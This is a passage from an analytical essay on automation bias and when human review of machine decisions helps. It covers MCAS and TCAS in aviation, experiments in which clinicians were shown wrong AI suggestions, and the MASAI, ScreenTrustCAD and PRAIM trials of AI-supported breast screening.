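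Before the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed the software to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and deactivate MCAS if their readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS could activate only once each time the angle became too high, and the pilot could always overcome it by pulling on the column. These changes mostly added automatic checks, whereas the original design had relied on the pilot to correct errors.

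### When it is safe to leave the pilot out

The clearest reason to take a decision away from the pilot is lack of time. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the pilot has no time to approve the system's action, just as nobody has time to read each order in high-speed trading. That reason did not apply to MCAS, which Boeing added to meet handling requirements rather than because pilots reacted too slowly. When an aircraft's nose rises too far, the pilot has other warnings and can push it down.

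Acting fast is useful only if the system has correctly detected the danger. TCAS and Auto GCAS each deal with one hazard that engineers can define geometrically, as two paths about to meet, and they do not intervene otherwise. MCAS also had a narrow purpose, but with one sensor it could not distinguish a raised nose from a faulty reading. A narrow purpose therefore gives little protection without a second source of evidence.

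For an override to work, the pilot must know about it and be able to use it in the time available. In the two MCAS accidents, the switches did not meet one or both of these conditions. But overrides also let pilots overrule a correct system, as at Überlingen. Michalski and Drozdowski found that on 696 of 122,068 airline flights over two weeks, TCAS was in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no resolution advisories. They believe most of these crews had selected that mode by mistake.

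These few systems are well known because they succeeded or failed, so they cannot show how much each condition contributes. The 737 MAX does show that meeting one condition is not enough, since its pilots had an override.

### Flying with fewer pilots

Manufacturers and regulators have also considered removing one of the two pilots from an airliner's cockpit. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, and both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole way alone.

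The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a three-year study of both ideas from a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The final report, released on 18 June 2025 according to African Pilot's *single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, concluded that an "equivalent level of safety" between extended minimum-crew and normal operations "can currently not be demonstrated". AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the risks that current cockpits could not adequately reduce: pilot incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking between pilots.

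AFM's headline overstates the finding. The study did not show that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two, which is different from showing that it is less safe, though a regulator may still have reason enough to refuse. EASA's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* also carries a disclaimer that it expresses the opinion of the outside organisation that did the work. FLYER reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots and has an interest in keeping two in the cockpit, welcomed the study.

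The Überlingen collision offers some evidence on both sides of whether a second pilot helps catch errors. The Boeing's copilot had left for the lavatory just before the first warning, and the captain, alone at the controls, flew the advisory correctly. He did not report the descent to the controller until 23 seconds after the advisory, when the copilot had returned and the radio frequency was free. The Tupolev had five people in its cockpit, but the one who questioned the descent could not persuade the others. Having a second pilot means someone else can question a decision, but this catches an error only if the first pilot listens.

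## Radiologists who are shown a wrong suggestion

A radiologist reading a mammogram has more time than a pilot responding to a collision warning, and the image usually contains the evidence against a wrong suggestion. Both conditions should favour deliberate correction. Researchers have tested whether radiologists make these corrections by intentionally showing them wrong suggestions.

### Ten right suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

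Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category. BI-RADS is a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next, though a category is not a diagnosis. With each image, the radiologists saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had prepared these suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

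Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the groups' average experience of reading mammograms. The last two columns below use the error formula. The catch rate here is the share of ratings that were right after a wrong suggestion, and the false override rate is the share that were wrong after a right suggestion.

| Readers | Average experience | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Errors when 30% of suggestions are wrong | Machine error rate above which review helps |
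|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% | 51% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% | 43% |
| 5 very experienced | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% | 28% |

By this calculation, a hospital that accepted every suggestion would have had a 30 per cent error rate. The very experienced readers did only slightly better than that, and the other two groups did worse. Experience more than doubled the catch rate but hardly changed the false override rate.

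The fall from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent does not measure how much the wrong suggestions harmed inexperienced readers' accuracy, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. These readers might have got many of the 12 cases wrong anyway. They may also have followed fewer than 80 per cent of the wrong suggestions, because a reader can reject one wrong category and choose another.

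Following the suggestions may even have been sensible for inexperienced readers, who gave median scores of nine out of ten for the system's accuracy and two for their own skill at rating mammograms. If they started with no idea how accurate the system was, and could tell that its first ten suggestions were right, they could reasonably put the chance that the next one would be right at about 92 per cent (11/12).

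In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) points out that systems in clinical use err far less often than 12 times in 40, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. If a system erred in 5 per cent of cases and the very experienced readers kept the same rates, their review would raise the error rate to about 20 per cent. But in that figure, any category other than the reference one is an error, and a neighbouring category may make little difference to the patient.

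Category ratings can also understate harm. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) assessed simulated breast-imaging cases with AI risk estimates. When the estimate was wrong but they chose the right category, they changed the patient's management to follow the estimate 19.4 per cent of the time.

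### Cancers that the software does not mark

Long before current AI systems, radiologists read mammograms with computer-aided detection software, which placed prompts on features that might indicate cancer so that readers would not overlook them. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed an experiment in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without prompts. According to AuntMinnieEurope, a standard analysis had found no net effect on detection. The reanalysis found both gains and losses, depending on the reader's sensitivity and the difficulty of the case.

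Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) also studied what readers did when the software failed. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, 20 readers looked at 60 sets of mammograms. The researchers later said they had focused on cancers the computer had failed to detect, including some where it had marked a different part of the image. Alberdi concluded that "the computer was biasing people's decisions".

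Patient Care reports figures that show how an average can hide such a bias. They cover cancers diagnosed within a year. Of the cancers the software had marked, readers found 83.1 per cent with its help and 82.7 per cent without. Of those it had not marked, they found 30.1 per cent with the software and 37.4 per cent without. At these rates, readers would find fewer cancers overall with the software than without it if it failed to mark more than about 5 per cent of them.

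Large comparisons in the United States found little or no gain from the software in routine screening. Gains on cancers the software marked could have offset losses on those it didn't, or the software could have had little effect on anyone. *The message matters*, a 2024 paper on how to word such prompts, cites several laboratory experiments in which people missed more cancers when a prompt failed than when they had no software. It also cites evidence that wrong prompts cause more false alarms, so that screening services recall more healthy women for further tests.

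A newer experiment included the unaided comparison that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 cases where the tool missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71 per cent alone and 39 per cent with the tool.

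The tool's false alarms did not make readers less accurate. On 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent with the tool and 21 per cent without it. Readers may have become less willing to recall women in the second round, when all of them used the tool. That would explain both the rise in correct clearances and the fall in sensitivity, so the tool may not have caused the whole fall. Chen's team had also picked the cases to include many AI errors, and the normal ones were evidently difficult, since readers cleared only 21 per cent of them unaided.

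Eye tracking showed that, on the cancers the tool had missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with the tool and 0.47 times without it, and each fixation was about 0.02 seconds shorter with the tool. These differences are statistically reliable but tiny compared with the fall in sensitivity. Many readers probably looked at the image much as they would have without the tool but reached a different conclusion, which is closer to the "looking-but-not-seeing" of the space-capsule experiments than to skipping a check.

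### When the suggestion follows the reader's own judgement

If readers err because they never form their own view, they should do better when they must read the image first. Filippo Pesapane's team at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tested both orders, as reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026). Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI recommendations, and finally with recommendations and heatmaps of the areas the system had responded to. The sessions were at least a month apart. The researchers had secretly changed 30 per cent of the recommendations by one category.

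The radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36.1 per cent) when they saw it before making their own reading, and abandoned a correct answer for it in 61 of 180 cases (33.9 per cent) when they saw it afterwards. Reading first seems to have given them little protection. The second figure is arguably worse, because those readers had already answered correctly, whereas some of those who saw the wrong recommendation first would have chosen that category anyway.

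Heatmaps cut both rates by about half, to 17.8 and 17.2 per cent. But the radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last session. The researchers had also altered the system's recommendations but not its underlying analysis. If the heatmaps still reflected the original analysis, they could help radiologists spot planted errors but would not help in the same way with genuine ones.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a working AI that made real errors. It distinguished automation bias from anchoring, in which a piece of information influences a later judgement. In the study, 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Pathologists usually make this estimate by eye because counting takes too long, and doctors use it to judge whether a genetic test will work. Two weeks later, the specialists estimated the same images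 with the AI's predictions on screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. They counted automation bias when a specialist's first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold and she moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI prediction. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent. The 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right, so the rate among cases where it could mislead must be higher.

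In another 29 assessments, a right prediction led a specialist who had been on the wrong side to correct herself. On this measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the estimates became more accurate. Their average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. The same software could therefore improve a hospital's estimates and worsen its decisions, if those decisions depend on which side of a threshold the estimate falls.

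Anchoring is a matter of degree, and it applies to right predictions as well as wrong ones. A common way to measure it is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40 per cent, sees an AI prediction of 60 and settles on 50, the estimate has moved halfway to the prediction and the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of this measure that always lies between 0 and 1, and found an average of 0.51. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the pathologist's first estimate had a coefficient of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had one of 0.44.

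A weight of one half is probably not a bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that people should move about halfway towards well-meant, independent advice but usually move only 30 per cent of the way. The specialists gave less weight to poor predictions, though they did not ignore them. Some of the movement may also have had nothing to do with the AI. People estimating by eye give somewhat different answers two weeks apart. Because the AI and the specialist were judging the same image, a second look could bring a poor first estimate closer to the AI's prediction even if the specialist never saw that prediction. No group made both estimates unaided, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 38 reversals were ordinary inconsistency.

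Reversals were equally common with and without time pressure, with 19 in each condition. The average error in those cases was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but with so few cases and such varied errors, the difference could easily be due to chance. The specialists gave the AI somewhat more weight under time pressure, an average of 0.54 compared with 0.48.

### Students and qualified radiographers

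Radiographers take X-ray images, and some also interpret them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) had 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers decide whether X-rays of the arm and hand showed anything abnormal. Each participant judged three examinations drawn at random from a set of 21. They used only the images at first, then saw an AI heatmap, and then saw the AI's diagnosis and percentage confidence. The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

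| Group and AI diagnosis | Correct alone | Correct after heatmap | Correct after AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Over all examinations, the AI's help raised students' accuracy from 49.9 to 54.3 per cent and radiographers' from 57.4 to 64.9 per cent. With that help, only the radiographers did better than the AI alone, which was 57.1 per cent accurate. The formula gives the same result. At these rates, review by radiographers reduces errors if the AI is wrong more than about 35 per cent of the time, while review by students does so only above about 46 per cent. This AI was wrong 43 per cent of the time, which is between the two thresholds.

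When working alone, both groups had been more accurate on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right. The AI evidently made its mistakes on different images from the ones people found difficult, so the reviewers had a chance to catch them. When a machine errs on the same cases that people find hard, as in the chatbot puzzles, a reviewer is less likely to catch the error.

The experiment is weak evidence about hospital practice. Unaided accuracy was close to chance, many participants viewed the X-rays on mobile phones, and the differences in accuracy between students and radiographers were not statistically significant. It does cast doubt on showing readers how confident the system is, a safeguard that Dratsch proposed in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). On one abnormal examination, Rainey's AI was 99.3 per cent confident in the wrong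 diagnosis.

Participants' trust in the AI fell during the experiment, from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers, although nobody told them the correct diagnoses. They must have judged the AI partly by comparing its output with what they could see.

### What experience protects against

More experienced readers resisted wrong advice better in all the experiments here that compared levels of experience, though the groups were often tiny. In Pesapane's experiment, the two least experienced radiologists followed 41.7 per cent of the wrong recommendations that came first, and the two most experienced followed 30.0 per cent. In Rosbach's statistical model, specialists with more than 15 years in the field gave the AI's prediction a weight about 0.18 lower than those with less than five. Students in Rainey's experiment reported changing their minds after 32.7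 per cent of AI diagnoses, compared with 19.3 per cent for radiographers.

Experience seems to help most against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on brain scans with and without AI. Of the scans on which the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable without the AI and 23 per cent with it. The share fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced readers. Dratsch's inexperienced readers were also much more likely than the others to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

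By contrast, Chen's readers worked in the National Health Service's breast-screening programme and still found far fewer of the cancers that the software had missed. An expert can examine a marked spot and recognise that it is harmless, but when the software misses a cancer, she has no mark to show her where to look. Training had a similarly uneven effect in the flight simulations.

Kahneman and Klein's account of skilled intuition explains this difference fairly well. Their second condition for such intuition was quick and clear feedback, which radiologists receive unevenly. When a screening service recalls a woman unnecessarily, further tests usually settle the matter within weeks. A cancer that a reader overlooks may not be found for a year or more, and then perhaps by another doctor. Readers therefore have more chances to learn what harmless findings look like than which cancers they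 tend to miss. None of these experiments measured the feedback readers received, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

A lack of deliberation explains less about these errors. Time pressure did not increase reversals among the pathology specialists, but people normally make that estimate quickly, so the ten-second limit may not have removed much deliberation. Pesapane's radiologists had formed a judgement before they gave it up. Looking for longer also does not help a reader who cannot recognise an early cancer, and Sánchez reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do. Sánchez also reports that training aimed only at reducing bias has had inconsistent results.

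People may also defer in the same way to any adviser who seems competent. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Deference alone is therefore not a reason for a hospital to get its first opinion from a second doctor rather than a machine, though the two may make different errors.

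Readers' own explanations suggest that both thinking and deference influence them. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they revised their ratings after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a category, they cited two reasons about equally often: the AI's output had helped them notice something they had overlooked, or they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI. They may have been mistaken about what persuaded them, like the pilots who remembered cues that had never appeared.

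## Breast screening in which software replaces a human reader

The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions in those experiments still read every image, so the results do not show what happens when a service stops using one of its readers. Many breast screening programmes have two people read every mammogram, and some are considering replacing one of them with software. Two Swedish studies and a German one measured how such arrangements affect the numbers of cancers found and healthy women recalled for tests.

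### Double reading

In double reading, two radiologists judge each mammogram. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration or a consensus meeting, where radiologists decide whether to recall the woman. Many programmes also do this when both readers suspect cancer. According to *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, double reading raises the number of cancers detected by 6 to 15 per cent. A meta-analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) put the gain at 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. A service therefore needs roughly 2,300 second readings to find one more cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

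In some places the second radiologist can see the first one's conclusion and so reviews it. In others, neither sees the other's conclusion until both have finished. Independent readers should find more of each other's mistakes, since Skitka's pairs of students showed that a second person may add little when two people share a task.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) took place in southwest Sweden, where the second reader normally sees the first reader's conclusion. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading supported by Transpara, a commercial program.

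The program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 to 10 the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists had instructions to read the images before displaying the marks, and to recall women in the top 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Both groups kept the consensus meeting. About 92 per cent of examinations in the AI-supported group therefore had one reader instead of two.

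Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported the screening results for all but 19 of the women:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
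| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists detected 29 per cent more cancers in the AI-supported group (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51 per cent), with almost the same number of false positives and 44 per cent fewer readings. The remaining radiologist also received the software's scores and marks, so removing the second reader did not by itself cause these gains. The trial shows that one radiologist with this software can do better than two without it, but leaves open whether a second radiologist with the software would have improved the results further.

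The designers deliberately used the tendency to follow a machine. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists who saw a low score to recall fewer healthy women, and those who saw a high score to miss fewer cancers. However, radiologists did not simply obey the program, and recalled only 38.9 per cent of women in its highest-risk category despite the instruction.

Radiologists' judgement was clearly useful for high scores. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI-supported group, 2,875 had a score of 10, and radiologists found cancer in 208 of them. If the service had automatically recalled everyone with that score, about 2,667 women would have had further tests without a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists reduced that number to 208. In the error formula, automatic recall at a score of 10 would have an error rate of 93 per cent, far above any plausible threshold for review to help.

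The gain in detection also seems to have grown during the trial. It was 20 per cent in the first analysis, which covered about 80,000 women. Subtracting those women from the final totals leaves 94 cancers detected in the AI-supported group and 59 in the other. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the software and come to trust it more, partly because they saw the test results of the women they recalled. If they are right, relying more on the software improved decisions here, as one would expect when the software is good and people get feedback on it. Chance could also explain much of the increase.

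### Cancers that appear between screenings

If a radiologist misses a cancer and the software gives it a low score, nobody orders a biopsy and the error stays hidden. Counting the cancers found at screening therefore cannot show how many cancers the readers missed. It can also make a programme look better for finding slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed the woman.

Interval cancers are a better test. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, often because the woman has noticed a symptom. They are diagnosed whether or not the software marked them, and they tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening.

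Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group (about 82 cancers) and 1.76 in the double-reading group (about 93). Sensitivity, counting interval cancers as missed, was 80.5 per cent with AI support and 73.8 per cent with double reading. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

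Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) presents the difference in interval cancers as a 12 per cent reduction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, correctly notes that the reduction was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The trial still met its goal, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent.

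A comparison of interval cancers can hide a change in how many visible cancers readers miss. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and saw no sign of cancer in 69 per cent. Some of these tumours may have been too small to see or may have grown after the screening. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs at screening. At that rate, only 19 to 28 of the 93 interval cancers in the double-reading group would have been clear misses. An 18 per cent increase would mean about 17 more interval cancers, and if all were visible at screening, clear misses would rise by 60 per cent or more. The trial makes such an increase unlikely but cannot exclude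 it.

Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers than double reading but prevented at most about 11 interval cancers. This is puzzling because random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers. Some of the other 65 may have counterparts in the double-reading group that will appear at later screenings, some may never have become dangerous, and some of the difference may be chance. Hernström and colleagues report that AI support did not increase detection of the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which offers some reassurance about harmless tumours. But it did find more of the intermediate grade, so some overdiagnosis remains possible.

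### Software as one of two readers

MASAI used software to decide how many people should read an examination, whereas ScreenTrustCAD used software as an additional reader of every examination. The study, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), included 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and a program made by Lunit judged each examination, and the radiologists did not see each other's conclusions or the program's. If any of the three judged an examination abnormal, two radiologists discussed the case with access to the program's output and decided whether to recall the woman.

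No human step disappeared in practice. Dembrower and colleagues worked out afterwards which cancers would have reached the discussion under different arrangements:

| First-stage readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the program | 261 |
| The program alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the program | 269 |

By subtraction, the program identified 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged, while the second radiologist identified 8 that neither the first radiologist nor the program had flagged. Replacing the second radiologist with the program would therefore lose 8 cancers and gain 19. Removing both first-stage radiologists would lose 23 and gain 19. The program and the radiologists evidently missed different cancers, so each could catch some that the other missed.

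Even with "the program alone", two radiologists discussed everything it flagged, so the decision was not fully automatic. Some improvement was also to be expected, because the researchers had chosen the program's threshold in advance so that, in older data, the program and one radiologist would find 2 per cent more cancers than two radiologists. A lower threshold can produce unnecessary recalls, but Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues report in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that, among recalled women, those flagged by the program had cancer more often than those flagged by a radiologist. The 2023 study, which Lunit partly funded, did not follow up women whom all three readers had cleared, so it cannot show how many cancers they all missed.

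Replacing a reader with software doesn't always increase cancer detection. *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening* found that replacing one radiologist with software in an Australian cohort cut the reading volume by 41.4 per cent and slightly lowered cancer detection. The effect also depends on which reader is replaced. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a simulation, used data from a programme whose second readers were more experienced and more accurate than its first readers, so replacing the second readers would be expected to result in fewer detected cancers than replacing the first.

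### A German study in which both readers stayed

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI support, so women were not assigned at random. The viewer was made by Vara, a company where at least one of the authors worked. An examination counted as AI-supported if either of its two readers used the viewer.

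The software tagged examinations it rated as very unlikely to show cancer as "normal". It also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared when a radiologist cleared an examination the software rated highly suspicious. The radiologist could then change her decision or reject the alert. This reverses the usual review step, because the software checks the radiologist's decision. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The other reader might have found some of those cancers anyway.

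After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, while recall rates were similar. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment matters because radiologists had used the AI viewer more often for easy cases. The software rated 59.4 per cent of the AI-supported examinations as normal, compared with 53.3 per cent of the others. Eisemann and colleagues ran several checks that supported the adjusted result, but a randomised trial would not have depended so heavily on adjustment.

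The three studies differ greatly in how much human reading they removed:

| Study | Human step removed | Human steps kept |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Second reading of about 92% of examinations | One reading of every examination, a second for the highest scores, and consensus meetings |
| ScreenTrustCAD | None in practice; one or both first readings in later calculations | Two readings of every examination, and consensus discussions |
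| PRAIM | None in practice; all reading of "normal" examinations in a later calculation | Two readings of every examination, and consensus conferences |

### Mammograms that no person reads

People read every mammogram in these studies, so the results show what they found in the examinations that the software rated lowest risk, and therefore what a service might miss by leaving those unread. The MASAI figures below come from the first analysis of its AI-supported group, and the PRAIM figures include women whose radiologists could not see the tag.

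| | MASAI, scores 1 to 7 | PRAIM, tagged "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all examinations | 76% | 57% |
| Cancers found by radiologists | 6 of 244 (2.5%) | 45 of 2,881 (1.6%) |
| Recalled women without a cancer diagnosis | 253 | 3,022 |
| Such recalls for each cancer found | 42 | 67 |

Leaving these examinations unread would reduce a service's total number of errors, but a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall are not equally bad. The service therefore has to decide whether finding one cancer justifies 42 or 67 unnecessary recalls and the work of reading thousands of mammograms. Among examinations scored 1 to 7 in MASAI, radiologists found one cancer for about every 5,000 they read. Reading that many takes about 100 hours at the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume.

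Eisemann and colleagues modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" examinations in the AI-supported group. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, compared with 17.6 per cent when people read every examination, and recalls would have been 15 per cent lower. Most of the benefit came from cancers that the software helped radiologists find in the other examinations, which outnumbered the few it would have missed.

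Some women with low scores still need attention for reasons the software cannot detect. In MASAI's first analysis, 114 of the 440 women recalled with scores of 1 to 9 had reported a symptom such as a lump. These symptoms resemble the broken leg in Meehl's example, a fact missing from the formula that can justify overriding its prediction. A service that leaves mammograms unread would still need someone to act on reported symptoms.

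Keeping a human reader doesn't guarantee a careful reading. PRAIM radiologists who used the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal", compared with 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. Radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged examinations in the AI-supported group and 0.23 in the control group, where the tag was hidden. The tag may have made them less watchful, but the comparison rests on 45 cancers in groups that were not randomised. Radiologists also recalled slightly more women from the tagged examinations when they could see the tag, which is hard to explain by reduced vigilance alone.

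### Why dividing the cases can work better than sharing them

Software that handles some cases alone and leaves the rest to people works differently from software that advises on every case. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested advice in an experiment with professional radiologists who read chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. The history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists tended to do better when the AI's prediction was confident and worse when it was uncertain.

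Agarwal and colleagues compared these judgements with those of an ideal reasoner who combined all the evidence correctly. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, and they treated the two as independent evidence even though both came from the same image. For example, suppose a disease is initially as likely as not, and a shadow on the X-ray raises a radiologist's estimate to 80 per cent. Independent evidence of the same strength from an AI should raise the estimate to 94 per cent, but if the AI has only responded to the same shadow, the estimate should stay near 80 per cent.

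More deliberation would not necessarily correct the second mistake, because a radiologist seldom knows which features of an image influenced the AI. The first mistake, underweighting good predictions, is the opposite of automation bias, though the same person can still follow some bad ones.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, it would usually be best to assign each case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. To see why, suppose an AI is confident about 600 of 1,000 X-rays and wrong on 2 per cent of them, but wrong on 30 per cent of the other 400. A radiologist working alone is wrong on 10 per cent of each group. With the AI's advice, she is wrong on 5 per cent of the first group and 14 per cent of the second.

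| Arrangement | Errors in 1,000 X-rays |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 132 |
| Radiologist alone | 100 |
| Radiologist with AI advice on every case | 86 |
| AI decides confident cases, radiologist decides the rest alone | 52 |

Giving the radiologist the AI's advice produces better results here than either achieves alone. Dividing the cases between them works much better still, because the radiologist doesn't make the AI's best predictions worse or see its worst ones. Eisemann and colleagues cite similar evidence from mammography. In a retrospective analysis by Leibig and others, software decided the cases it was confident about and referred the uncertain ones to radiologists, which worked better than using only the software or only radiologists.

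Dividing the cases works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which was not always true of Rainey's AI. MASAI shows that sharing cases can also work. Its radiologists had the AI's scores and marks on the difficult cases, and still found more cancers without raising more false alarms.

### Errors that would be hard to notice

A service that stopped reading low-risk mammograms would have trouble noticing if the software got worse. At PRAIM's rate, a site that screened 10,000 women a year and left 57 per cent of examinations unread would miss about one cancer a year that radiologists would have found. If that number doubled, the site might need many years to tell the change from chance. It would also have no human readings to compare with the software's output unless people still read a random sample.

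The software may also behave differently when the women or the equipment change. Transpara's makers had calibrated it to place about a tenth of examinations at each score, but in MASAI's first analysis it gave 21 per cent a score of 1 and only 7 per cent a score of 10. As a result, fewer women than intended had a second reader, though the results were still good. MASAI used one make of mammography machine and one AI system, and most of its radiologists were experienced. PRAIM tested more equipment, but only among women aged 50 to 69. ScreenTrustCAD excluded women with breast implants because nobody had validated the program for them.

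Software can also miss some of the same cancers as radiologists, which makes it less useful as a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45 per cent. The update therefore mainly improved the software on cancers that radiologists could already find. Many of the other interval cancers were probably invisible at screening, so the result doesn't prove that the software has a correctable fault. It still shows that a programme could upgrade its software and see no improvement on the cancers its readers miss.

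Removing readers may eventually change the skills of the radiologists who remain. MASAI allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read alone, and they had gained that experience in a programme where two people read every mammogram. If software took over the ordinary cases, experienced radiologists might lose some skill, and new ones would see fewer normal mammograms and have fewer chances to compare their judgements with a colleague's. A much higher proportion of the mammograms new radiologists read would show cancer. In MASAI's first analysis, radiologists found cancer in one in 14 women with a score of 10, compared with about one in 5,000 with scores of 1 to 7. Radiologists trained mainly on high-scoring mammograms might become better at recognising cancer but worse at recognising harmless variation. The trial was too short to show either effect.

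## Prescribing and diagnosis with computer advice

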